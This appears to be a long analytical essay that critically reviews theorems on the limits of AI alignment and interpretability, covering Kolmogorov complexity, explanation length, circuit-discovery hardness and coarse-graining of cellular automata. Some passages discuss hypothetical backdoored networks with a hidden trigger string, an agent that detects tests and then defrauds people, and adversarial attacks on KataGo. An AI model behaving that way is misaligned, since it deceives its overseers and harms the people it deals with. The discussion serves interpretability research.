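Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* and conclude that it is mathematically impossible to align a sufficiently general AI fully with human values. They reason that general intelligence requires computational universality. More limited systems, such as those confined to Presburger arithmetic (which has addition but no general multiplication), are predictable but not expressive enough. According to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove. When a universal AI meets such a statement, it must fall back on heuristics or outside data, and the results may be unpredictable. A supervisor enforcing constraints on the AI would be incomplete in the same way, so no finite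 stack of supervisors can guarantee control. They recommend accepting misalignment and cultivating many AIs with different goals that keep one another in check.

The argument infers too much about particular programs from the universality of the machines that run them. Undecidability theorems, like the time hierarchy theorem, only rule out a single procedure that works for every program. A laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, yet a programmer can prove that a given sorting program on it sorts every list. It is also possible to constrain an AI without predicting its thoughts. A universal computer whose only output is a wire to a lamp can only switch the lamp on and off, whatever it computes. Such a machine would be nearly useless, so there may well be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but incompleteness does not establish one.

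Unpredictability is also different from misalignment. A doctor who relies on experience and test results because she can't prove that a diagnosis is correct is still trying to cure the patient.

The theorems concern machines with unlimited memory and time, but a real network is finite. Take a small language model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. It has roughly 10^4,699 possible inputs of full length, and one pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations. An exhaustive check would therefore eventually answer any precise question about what the model outputs in a single pass. Systems that feed their outputs back in and write to external memory can compute for much longer than one pass, and with unlimited memory they could be universal. But a deterministic system with M bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^M states,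 so it must eventually stop or repeat itself.

The results that do apply to finite systems, such as the P-completeness of Rule 110, concern how the computation needed for prediction grows in the worst case. Checking every input is still infeasible, since nobody will ever test a network on 10^4,699 inputs. Anyone who wants a guarantee that covers all of them must first find a description of the network that is short enough to reason from.

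## The view that a faithful explanation is too long or too hard to find

We might lack a description of the network short enough to reason from, either because every accurate description is too long to read or because a short one exists but nobody can find it. Researchers proved theorems about both possibilities in 2025 and 2026. Putting numbers into these theorems shows that some are a good deal weaker than the conclusions the researchers draw from them.

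### How fast error falls with length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a network as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g. The error E(f, g) is either the average disagreement between f and g over the inputs people actually use, or the largest disagreement over all possible inputs. The explanation error function gives the least error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve:

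ε_f(k) = the smallest E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

If k is ten million bits, about the length of a thick textbook, then ε_f(k) is the error of the best textbook anyone could write about the network.

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation g that is significantly simpler than the network f must disagree with it on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, could therefore not be larger than K(g). The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition of K(f), and it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong.

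The fraction of inputs that a short explanation gets wrong can be tiny. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, so picking out one of them takes about 15,600 bits. Suppose the model follows a simple rule everywhere except on a million inputs scattered at random. Listing the exceptions takes nearly sixteen billion bits, about the size of the weight file of a billion-weight network, and the gap theorem correctly implies that no exact explanation can be much shorter. But an explanation that states only the rule is wrong on just one input in 10^4,693.

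Everything of practical interest therefore depends on the shape of ε_f(k) between the two ends. If E is the largest disagreement, and any wrong output counts as an error of 1, the curve has no shape. It stays at 1 until k reaches K(f) and then drops to 0. With average error, the curve can fall early or late. (Rao claims that average error also stays above zero until k reaches K(f). That fails when some inputs never occur, because an explanation can be wrong about them at no cost.)

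Two functions on 2^20 inputs, about a million, show how different the curves can be. Each function is a table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every input. Coin tosses filled in the first table. The second follows a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, apart from a random 1% of entries, where the value is flipped. Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives the approximate length of the best description at each level of error:

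| Share of entries wrong | Coin-toss table | Rule with 1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,049,000 bits | 86,000 bits |
| 1% | 964,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10% | 557,000 bits | 1,000 bits or fewer |
| 25% | 198,000 bits | 1,000 bits or fewer |

Allowing 1% error shortens the description of the coin-toss table by less than a tenth, and that of the rule with exceptions by almost 99%. An exact description is long in both cases, but a good approximation is long only for the coin-toss table.

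Rao also has a theorem about random tables, but it overstates how hard they are to explain. According to the theorem, for nearly every random table with 2^n entries, any explanation up to almost the full length of the table gets at least a quarter of the entries wrong. But an explanation that copies three quarters of the table and fills in the rest with whichever value is more common there would get at most one entry in eight wrong. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, close to the 19% that Shannon's theory gives.

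An exact description can be arbitrarily long even when a short one predicts almost perfectly. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They start from a simple probability distribution over outputs and move a small amount of probability onto one output whose shortest description is very long. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that output, so it is very long too. The original distribution still predicts nearly as well, and they can make the difference as small as they like by moving less probability.

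Rao gives explicit lengths for explanations of smooth functions. Suppose f takes d numbers between 0 and 1 as input, and its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. One can divide the input space into small cubes and record the value of f at the centre of each. Keeping the error below δ takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits. With ten cubes along each side, ten inputs require ten billion cubes, and twenty require a hundred billion billion.

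Rao argues that this growth is part of why networks with many inputs are hard to explain. However, the grid gives a length that is always enough, and a particular function may need far less. Rao also claims a lower bound for every smooth function, but a constant function is a counterexample, since a single number explains it exactly. The exponential growth does occur for the hardest smooth functions, but the theorems don't determine whether training produces such functions.

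### What an accurate network's explanation must contain

A limit specific to capable networks has to use the fact that they perform well, and Suzuki and Wang found a way to do this. Given a question x, the network assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each possible answer y. The surprise of the right answer is log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits, which is one bit if its probability is 1/2 and ten bits if it is 1/1,024. When a network performs well, this surprise is low. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation e completely faithful if a fixed program can compute Q(y|x) from e to any desired precision.

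Suppose someone has the question x and the explanation e, and a friend who knows the right answer wants to send it in as few bits as possible. Both can use e to work out the probability of every answer. They divide a line of length 1 into stretches, one for each answer, with lengths equal to the answers' probabilities. The friend then sends a binary fraction that falls inside the right answer's stretch. A stretch of length p contains a fraction with only about log₂(1/p) digits, so the message is about as long as the network's surprise at the right answer.

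The explanation, the message and a fixed decoding program are together a program that produces y from x. They can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x). Hence

length of e + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x) − small terms,

where the small terms are a constant and about twice the logarithm of e's length. If the right answers are complex and the network is rarely surprised by them, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and a readable explanation cannot all occur together. It covers mechanism as well as behaviour, they point out, if one counts the network's internal values as part of its output.

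For a single question, the inequality is very weak. C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant, because a program can contain the answer and print it. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so the inequality never requires an explanation of it to be longer than a page or two. If the network is nearly certain of its answer, an "explanation" that only states the answer already satisfies the bound. Suzuki and Wang correctly observe that an explanation of the whole network must be at least as long as the explanation for any one question, up to a constant, but this only raises the minimum to the length of the most complex single answer.

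The inequality becomes much stronger if one applies it to many questions at once, a step that Suzuki and Wang do not take. Treat a list of N questions as one long input and the list of N right answers as one long output. An explanation of the whole network covers the list once one adds a short instruction to take the questions one by one, and the surprises add up:

length of e + total surprise ≥ C(all N answers | all N questions) − small terms.

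The right-hand side can now grow with every question, but the left-hand side still contains only one explanation.

Whether this makes the explanation long depends on what kind of complexity the answers have. Suppose each of a million questions asks for the outcome of 100 fresh coin tosses, so the answers have a complexity of about 100 million bits. No network can predict the tosses, so the best one gives every sequence the same probability. Its surprise is then 100 bits per question, or 100 million bits in total. The surprise cancels the complexity, and the sentence "all sequences are equally likely" explains the network completely. Suzuki and Wang give the general reason, which is that average surprise can never fall below the entropy of the answers, meaning the unpredictability that remains once the question is known. Pure unpredictability therefore never forces an explanation to be longer.

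Now suppose the million questions ask for people's telephone numbers, each a random string of ten digits. Unlike the coin tosses, the numbers never change, so a network can learn them. Each number takes 33 bits, so the directory has a complexity of about 33 million bits. A network that has memorised it and gives each right number a probability of 99% has less than 15,000 bits of surprise over the whole list. Nearly all of the 33 million bits must then be in the explanation, making it longer than three thick textbooks.

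A language model memorises many arbitrary facts, such as dates, surnames and the spellings of drug names. Suppose that training stores two bits of arbitrary fact in each weight, an eighth of the space in a sixteen-bit file. A completely faithful explanation of a billion-weight model would need at least two billion bits, or two hundred textbooks. At a tenth of a bit per weight, it would still fill ten textbooks. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night for a year would read about four billion bits of text. So the conclusion that nobody could absorb a complete explanation does not depend much on the exact figure.

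It is less clear that length of this kind prevents understanding. "The network looks up the name in a stored list, and here is the list" is a long explanation, but anyone can understand it without reading the whole list. Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. They discuss the objection that a long text may be easy to follow if it is regular, and reply that a short program could then replace it. This reply does not cover the stored list, which is easy to understand even though it is too irregular for a short program to replace. The inequality limits the total length of an explanation but does not show that the difficult part is long.

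The result also doesn't rule out good approximate explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave these to future work, but the derivation doesn't require the probabilities to come from the network, so the same inequality applies to the predictions of a partly correct explanation. If someone keeps the sentence about the stored list but removes the list itself, the explanation gives every ten-digit number equal probability. It loses 33 bits on every question about a telephone number and nothing on other questions. A reader of the shorter explanation also knows in advance where it will fail.

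The minimum length also has an upper limit. Suppose a program of m bits could compute the true probabilities of the answers. By the same coding argument, that program and a message could reconstruct the answers, and no network can predict the answers better on average than the true probabilities do. So the minimum length that the inequality sets for an explanation is, on average, at most about m bits, though an actual explanation may be longer. Suzuki and Wang accept that a short program for the task would remove the problem. They hypothesize that no such program exists for tasks like writing text, since nobody got good results before large language models, but they say that calculation cannot confirm this. The history shows only that nobody wrote such a program. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program might exist that nobody could ever have run.

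Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for a given use, and that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete. This advice is reasonable even if memorised facts account for most of the length of a faithful explanation. Rao goes further and claims that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error, but the gap theorem would support that only if "negligible" meant zero.

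### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, defends the much stronger claim in the title with a proof by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a large language model, the explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that covers every input. Such a rule set is equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, and Cheng concludes that its valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

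Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates a complete rule set with an expert system, the term has to include every possible rule set, regardless of its size or author. But Cheng's historical evidence covers only the systems that people managed to write by hand. The failure of those systems is good evidence that interviewing specialists is a poor way to build a language model, but much weaker evidence about what a team could write down after training a model and studying its weights.

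A language model's code and weights are a complete set of rules. Suzuki and Wang count them as a completely faithful explanation that is too long to read. Cheng could answer that nobody would call these rules human-readable, but then Cheng's claim would be about length and readability, and the comparison with expert systems would add nothing to it.

Cheng wants a deeper barrier to explanation than length. He uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and much else. Cheng first allows that a thick enough manual could, in theory, set out Ding's skill, but then argues that writing it down is impossible in principle, because the variables depend on one another continuously and rules are discrete. Physics has many counterexamples, such as Newton's theory of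 gravity, in which every body continuously affects every other and the law fits on one line. Language models are also an odd example of the barrier, since they run on digital computers that store each weight as a finite string of bits.

Even if no rule set captured everything a model does, the missing part need not be the valuable part. A memorised telephone directory, for example, makes an explanation very long, but most people would not miss it. To show that the valuable capabilities are the unexplainable ones, Cheng would have to examine capabilities one at a time, and Cheng's proof by contradiction has no such step. Cheng does not dismiss interpretability research, and recommends that it focus on the most dangerous blind spots.

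### Short descriptions that nobody can find

Some dangerous blind spots would take little space to describe. Suppose a network behaves well unless its input contains one particular random 100-bit string, which makes it do something harmful. Adding this exception to an otherwise complete explanation takes a few hundred bits. An explanation that omits it has almost no average error, so ordinary testing won't reveal the omission. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases is justified here, but the difficulty is finding the string among 2^100 candidates, not the length of the explanation.

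The uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity limits what either side of the dispute can prove about this difficulty. Researchers can't certify that an explanation is the shortest, and sceptics can't prove that a network's shortest exact description is longer than the constant L in Chaitin's theorem. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), L is often no more than a few thousand on typical universal computers, while frontier models have encoded terabytes of information. So nobody can prove that the shortest exact description of one of these models is anywhere near as long as the model itself.

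The right-hand side of Suzuki and Wang's inequality is the complexity of a particular list of answers, and nobody can prove that this exceeds L either. The figure of 33 million bits in the telephone example is justified only because the numbers are assumed to have been drawn at random. For real text, the minimum length is a conjecture.

Researchers can explain a network without finding the shortest explanation, as long as the one they have is short enough and accurate enough. They can check accuracy by sampling. If an explanation correctly predicts the network's output on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from normal use, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 such inputs. This test would miss the 100-bit string, but so would the same test of the shortest possible explanation.

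Cryptography gives a stronger reason for pessimism. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long output that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the seed's length. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the secret key. Finzi and colleagues mention that the random-number generator in JAX, a machine-learning library, works this way. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on closely related assumptions.

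Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the generator produces a billion. The output can be described by the seed and a page or so of code, and a computer can quickly produce it from that description, so it is neither incompressible nor irreducible. The only obstacle is finding the description. If the generator is secure, nobody who sees only the output can feasibly do that, or predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Trying all the seeds would take 2^256 attempts.

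Ordinary measures of information do not register this obstacle, and Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity partly to do so. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data and run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average surprise of P at the data.

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that much computing time can extract. The program's average surprise on the data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains random to such an observer.

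Finzi and colleagues proved that nearly all of a secure generator's output counts as random. The ordinary entropy of the billion bits is only 256 bits, because the 256-bit seed determines all of them. But a program without the seed would have to add up the probabilities over all 2^256 seeds to use that fact, which takes too long. The best program that finishes in time treats the bits as coin tosses. The surprisal of the data under that program is about a billion bits, and the program's length, the epiplexity, is close to a small constant.

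Epiplexity also gives a better account of networks that seem trivial when measured by Kolmogorov complexity. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned to play at a superhuman level from only the rules and a training procedure. Both are simple to describe, and together with the random seed they form an exact description of the trained network that is probably far shorter than its weights. Suzuki and Wang's inequality therefore can't show that a faithful explanation must be longer than this description. But the description is nearly useless as an explanation, because the only way to use it is to repeat the whole training run, and reading it doesn't reveal why the system prefers one move to another.

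Once there is a time limit on using the explanation, "train it again" no longer qualifies. Any program that runs within the limit and predicts the data as well as the winning program must be at least as long as the epiplexity, since a shorter one would have won. Epiplexity therefore sets a minimum length for explanations that people could use in practice, which Suzuki and Wang's inequality does not. Finzi and colleagues have proved little about how high this minimum can be. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), they showed that for some data it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. For a billion bits, that is on the order of thirty bits. They therefore estimate epiplexity by training networks and measuring how quickly the error falls. They report that in a typical dataset epiplexity is orders of magnitude smaller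 than the random part.

The cryptographic argument is limited when applied to a trained network, because the generator is secure against observers who see only its output, and an interpretability researcher also has the weights. If the network used a secret seed, the seed would have to be somewhere in the file. Training is also an efficient procedure, so it cannot find structure that is hidden from every efficient observer. A network trained only on the generator's output, for example, could not learn to predict that output.

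Still, a mechanism that training builds into a network's weights could be hard to read back out. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Whether the same is true of networks depends on how hard it is to search inside them, and there are theorems about that too.

### Searching for circuits

Many researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that carry out a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. These networks, made of plain layers of neurons, are also a component of the transformers behind language models.

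One problem Adolfi and colleagues studied is to take a network, a single input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that none exists. Trying every set of neurons is infeasible, since there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 neurons out of 1,000. The researchers found that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size would also give a fast method for many well-known problems, such as optimal scheduling, for which nobody has found one.

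They also showed that many of these problems remain hard even for networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest does not help in general either, because for many of the problems no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Like most results of this type, these depend on unproved but widely believed assumptions, such as that P differs from NP. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible.

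Finding a less demanding kind of circuit is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal destroys the behaviour. It may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. For one input, a simple procedure can find such a circuit. The whole network gives the right output, and the network with every neuron removed presumably does not. The procedure puts the neurons in any order, removes the first half and tests the output. If the output is still right, it removes half of the remaining neurons. If not, it puts half of the removed neurons back. In a network with a million neurons, repeating this for about twenty tests leads to a set that works but fails when one particular neuron is removed.

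A circuit of this kind may be far from the smallest, but it gives a researcher a neuron to experiment on and a smaller set to study. However, a circuit can match the network on the inputs someone tested and fail on others, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that requiring a match on all inputs can make a problem harder. They think this helps explain why experimenters have repeatedly found circuits that looked faithful and turned out not to be.

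The hardness results concern the worst case, so they may not apply to the networks that training produces. A proof of NP-hardness typically builds networks that encode a difficult puzzle, so that finding the small circuit would solve the puzzle. Training might never produce a network like that. Engineers routinely solve large instances of scheduling and other NP-hard problems, because the instances that arise in practice have structure that a good program can exploit. Finding circuits may also be feasible in practice, since Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some circuit problems into well-studied ones for which good practical methods exist.

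They defend worst-case analysis on two grounds. First, they argue that so little is known about which networks are easy to interpret that it makes sense to start by asking what is possible without any assumptions. Second, they think experiments support the theory, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that are not faithful. The first point is a good reason to do the mathematics, but it does not support a forecast about trained networks. The experimental failures fit the theory, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the methods are young and crude. It would be more informative to measure how the work needed to find a faithful circuit grows as networks trained on the same task get larger.

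## The view that goals can be short while actions stay unpredictable

Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move in an unfamiliar position without running the program or something about as strong, but almost anyone can predict that it will beat them. Critics made this point against the argument that an agent and its environment are irreducible together. They accepted that nobody will predict an advanced agent's actions in detail, but denied that this makes interpretability useless for safety. The most important facts, such as whether the agent is deceiving its operators, are coarse, and may be easy to extract even when the details are not.

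For example, researchers might find a computation inside an agent that seems to check whether it is in a test environment. If they changed the result of that check and the agent started trying to defraud the people it was dealing with, they would have learned something important without predicting its individual actions. The critics called this picture unrealistically optimistic and claimed only that irreducibility does not rule it out.

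### Knowing the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, developed the idea in two essays from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't play chess as well as Garry Kasparov, so he can't predict every move Kasparov would make. If he could, he could play as well by making those moves himself. Yet he is confident that Kasparov will win a game against an ordinary player. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't tell which way her driver will turn at each junction, but she expects to arrive at the airport.

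Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win because he believes Kasparov picks his moves in order to win, not because he knows roughly which moves are likely. Suppose he assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves, so that the moves he rates at 10% occur a tenth of the time. A program that picked moves at random with those probabilities would be just as hard for him to predict, move by move, as Kasparov is, but it would lose.

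This kind of unpredictability depends on who is predicting. A strong chess program can foresee many of a weaker player's moves, but no one can shortcut an irreducible process. A system can be unpredictable in both ways, but a person's failure to predict a stronger player is not evidence of irreducibility.

A prediction about the result still needs some basis. For AlphaZero, the obvious basis is its record, but researchers could also examine how the network works. If they found that a network searches through possible continuations and gives high values to positions where it is clearly winning, they could guess, before seeing a single game, that it plays well. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), a podcast episode about chess networks, the researcher Erik Jenner pointed out that strong human players and hand-written programs have to think about future moves, and asked whether networks also look ahead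 or just have very good heuristics.

The answer affects how far one can trust the prediction, because a program that looks ahead can work out what to do in a strange position, whereas a heuristic may fail there. KataGo is a Go program that beats the best humans, and "it will win" was an excellent prediction until researchers searched for exceptions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent did not play Go well in general, but it steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

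### What makes a coarse description true

*Real Patterns*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), offers a test for whether a goal is more than a convenient way of talking about a system. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

His example was a set of pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The dots alternate between ten black and ten white, and each picture has a different amount of random noise. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 73 bits to specify, so the rule and its exceptions are together much shorter than the 900 bits of the full picture. If 25% are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the pattern is still real but saves far fewer bits. At 50%, the pattern saves no bits and is no longer there.

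Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind. They let us predict what people do from a description far shorter than a list of bodily movements, though the predictions sometimes fail. He applied the same reasoning to the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which one can build a universal computer. Suppose someone programs that computer to play chess. An observer who recognises the chess player can predict its next move by working out what a good move would be, instead of updating an enormous grid of cells, but will sometimes be wrong.

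Dennett's test for a real pattern doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the pattern. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator passes the test, but no feasible search will find its pattern. Likewise, if an agent has a goal, its behaviour may have a compact description that nobody knows.

### How long a policy can be

A simple inequality relates the length of an agent's policy to the length of its goal. Suppose an agent acts by giving its goal and its model of the world to a planner, a procedure that works out what to do. Then

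K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(world model) + K(planner) + c.

The bound holds because the shortest programs for the three parts can be combined into a program for the policy, by adding a fixed program that passes the goal and the world model to the planner and outputs the planner's choice. The shortest program for the policy can't be longer than this combined program. The constant c covers the length of the fixed program. Marking where each part ends takes a few more bits, which grow only as the logarithm of the parts' lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a version of this bound in which the environment is already known.

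A policy's description doesn't have to grow with the number of situations it covers, even though there may be more of them than atoms in the universe. A planner can also turn a one-line goal into moves that no human would think of, and these moves don't lengthen the description because the planner generates them.

The world model may be by far the longest part of a full explanation of an agent. Suppose the billion-weight model that memorised two hundred textbooks' worth of arbitrary facts acted as an agent with a thousand-bit goal. If its actions depended on all those facts, a faithful explanation of its whole policy would be at least as long as the facts themselves, while the goal would fit in a paragraph. An agent's goal can therefore be short even if a complete explanation of its policy is too long.

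A goal may be short only because the world model contains most of the information needed to specify it. "Keep the customer satisfied" is four words, but a program that pursues it has to distinguish satisfied customers from unsatisfied ones. If the world model already contains that concept, the goal only needs to point to it, which takes few bits. A researcher who finds the pointer must still work out what it points to, and the agent's concept of satisfaction might include customers who have merely stopped complaining.

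The inequality gives no evidence about whether a particular agent has these three parts. It also does not limit how long the planner takes to run, as chess illustrates.

### Chess in a few pages or eighteen terabytes

A programmer could specify perfect chess in a few pages of code, with perhaps one line for the goal of winning. The program would contain the rules and, from any position, search every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. It would then work backwards and pick the move with the best guaranteed result, preferring the quickest win if there is one.

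Nobody can run this program from the opening position. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated that there are about 5 × 10^44 legal chess positions. A machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need roughly fifteen billion billion years to examine them all. The program determines every move of perfect play, yet nobody knows whether its first move wins or only draws.

When few pieces are left, an endgame tablebase gives the same play almost instantly. Its builders start from every possible checkmate and mark the positions from which a player can reach one in a single move. They then mark the positions from which the opponent can't avoid those, and continue backwards until they can mark no more. They store the result for every position, so a player who consults the table only has to compare the entries for the available moves.

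The drawback of tablebases is their size. The Syzygy tablebases, which cover every position with up to seven pieces including the kings, take up about 18.4 terabytes. Those for up to six pieces take up about 149 gigabytes, so adding the seventh piece made the tablebases more than a hundred times larger. The larger set covers about 424 trillion positions, or about a third of a bit per position. The Lomonosov tablebases, built at Moscow State University, also record the exact number of moves to mate and take up about 140 terabytes.

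| Description of endgame play | Length | Work to find a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and exhaustive search | A few pages | Enormous, even with seven pieces |
| Seven-piece Syzygy tables | 18.4 terabytes | A few lookups |

The tables are deep in Bennett's sense, meaning that they have a short description but generating them from it takes a long computation. Their size is therefore no evidence that the policy is complex. Judging the length of the shortest description by the size of the file, as one might with a network's weights, would overestimate it by a factor of billions.

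The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, and partial searches of eight-piece endings have found even longer wins. People do not understand play like this. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, said of a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Yet the winning side makes every move because it leads to the quickest forced win. That explanation is complete and correct, but it doesn't help anyone see what a particular move accomplishes.

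People can sometimes learn to win an endgame with an understanding that is far from an exact description of its tablebase. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook defended by a computer using a tablebase. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but the computer's defence was so unfamiliar that Browne failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. He studied the ending for about two weeks, tried again from a position that was also a win in 31, and won on the fiftieth move.

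### Summaries that follow their own rule

Browne used an approximate, higher-level description of an exact process. Physicists often do this, as with the gas laws. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether such descriptions work for cellular automata, including some suspected of being irreducible.

Their procedure replaces each block of N cells with a single summary cell. They choose a function that assigns a summary state to every possible block, then run the original rule for N steps on every arrangement of three neighbouring blocks. Information travels at most one cell per step, so the three blocks determine what the middle one becomes. The summary works if arrangements with the same summary states always give the middle block the same new summary state. The summary cells then follow their own rule, which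 one can run without the original. Otherwise, the researchers try another function or block size.

Rule 146, which also appeared in Wolfram's rule arrays, is a good example because readers can check the result by hand. A cell becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and summarised each block as 1 if it was 111 and as 0 otherwise.

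Three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s. If the first came from 100, the next neighbourhood begins with 00, so it must be 001 to give a 1. The third neighbourhood then begins with 01, which always gives 0. If the first came from 001, the second neighbourhood begins with 01 and gives 0. By the same reasoning, five adjacent 1s can come only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start. This is Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. It is one of the simplest automata, and its solid regions of 1s shrink steadily from both ends.

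The summary exactly predicts the decay of large solid regions but gives no information about the rest of the pattern, which is nearly all of it. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111. After one summary step the share falls to one in 512, and after two to about one in 33,000. From then on the summary is almost all 0s, while the cells underneath continue their irregular pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by mirroring, swapping 0s and 1s, or both. Rule 154 belongs to the class of automata with periodic or nested patterns, so failing to find a summary does not reliably indicate irreducibility.

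Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched further, looking for two-state summaries with blocks of up to seven cells, for which there are about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. Their program fills in a function one block at a time and abandons it as soon as two entries conflict, which rules out vast numbers of functions at once. They found 56 new pairs of rules in which one summarises the other, but still no summary for the same 16 rules. Dzwinel and Magiera (2015) had used a method that allows summaries with more states and, according to *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021), found that Rules 30 and 45 and their close relatives seem to be the only ones without a useful summary. No one has proved that larger blocks wouldn't work.

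The count of 240 includes some summaries that predict very little. For Rule 110, which is a universal computer, one summary marks a block of five cells as 1 if it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise. The rule never produces 01010, so the summary is 0 everywhere after the starting row. This prediction is correct, but it only rules out one small pattern.

Other summaries are more informative. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld treated Rule 184 as a model of single-lane traffic, where a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. They summarised each pair of cells by the number of cars in it. The summary loses the cars' exact positions but still shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where there are jams. They also summarised a different universal automaton, which has fourteen states, by tracking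 three kinds of persistent structure and ignoring everything more complicated.

A summary can discard two kinds of detail. The first kind has no lasting effect on the automaton. With blocks of twelve cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of Rule 110's 4,096 block states without losing anything that affects its long-run behaviour. The second kind can greatly affect the cells without affecting the summary. In Rule 146, changing one cell inside a block can alter the pattern over an ever-growing region, yet the summary stays the same as long as the block is not 111 before or after the change. A summary can turn a complex rule into a simple one only by discarding the second kind.

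Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that limited computing power caused the 16 failures. They argued that large-scale rules always have low Kolmogorov complexity. For blocks of seven cells, the full rule table takes about fifteen million bits to write out, but a short loop can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. They conjectured that this structure makes a summary almost certain to exist at a large enough scale, and supported the conjecture with experiments on thousands of random rules.

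Part of that evidence concerns patterns that a rule can never produce, which lead to the same nearly empty summary as for Rule 110. Rule 30 has no such patterns, so any summary of it would have to be of a more interesting kind. A cell's next value is its left neighbour's value, sometimes flipped, so one can construct a predecessor for any pattern by choosing the predecessor's two rightmost cells and working out the rest from right to left.

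The summaries of complex automata show that a system with complex details can still be predictable at some level. They don't show that an agent's goal provides a useful summary. In chess, the result of a position under perfect play is a summary with three states: a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Its rule is very simple, because the state never changes if both sides play perfectly. But finding the state requires solving the position, whereas the automata's summaries can be read from a few cells. To use an agent's goal as a shortcut, people also need a way to tell, with little computation, how close the agent is to achieving it.

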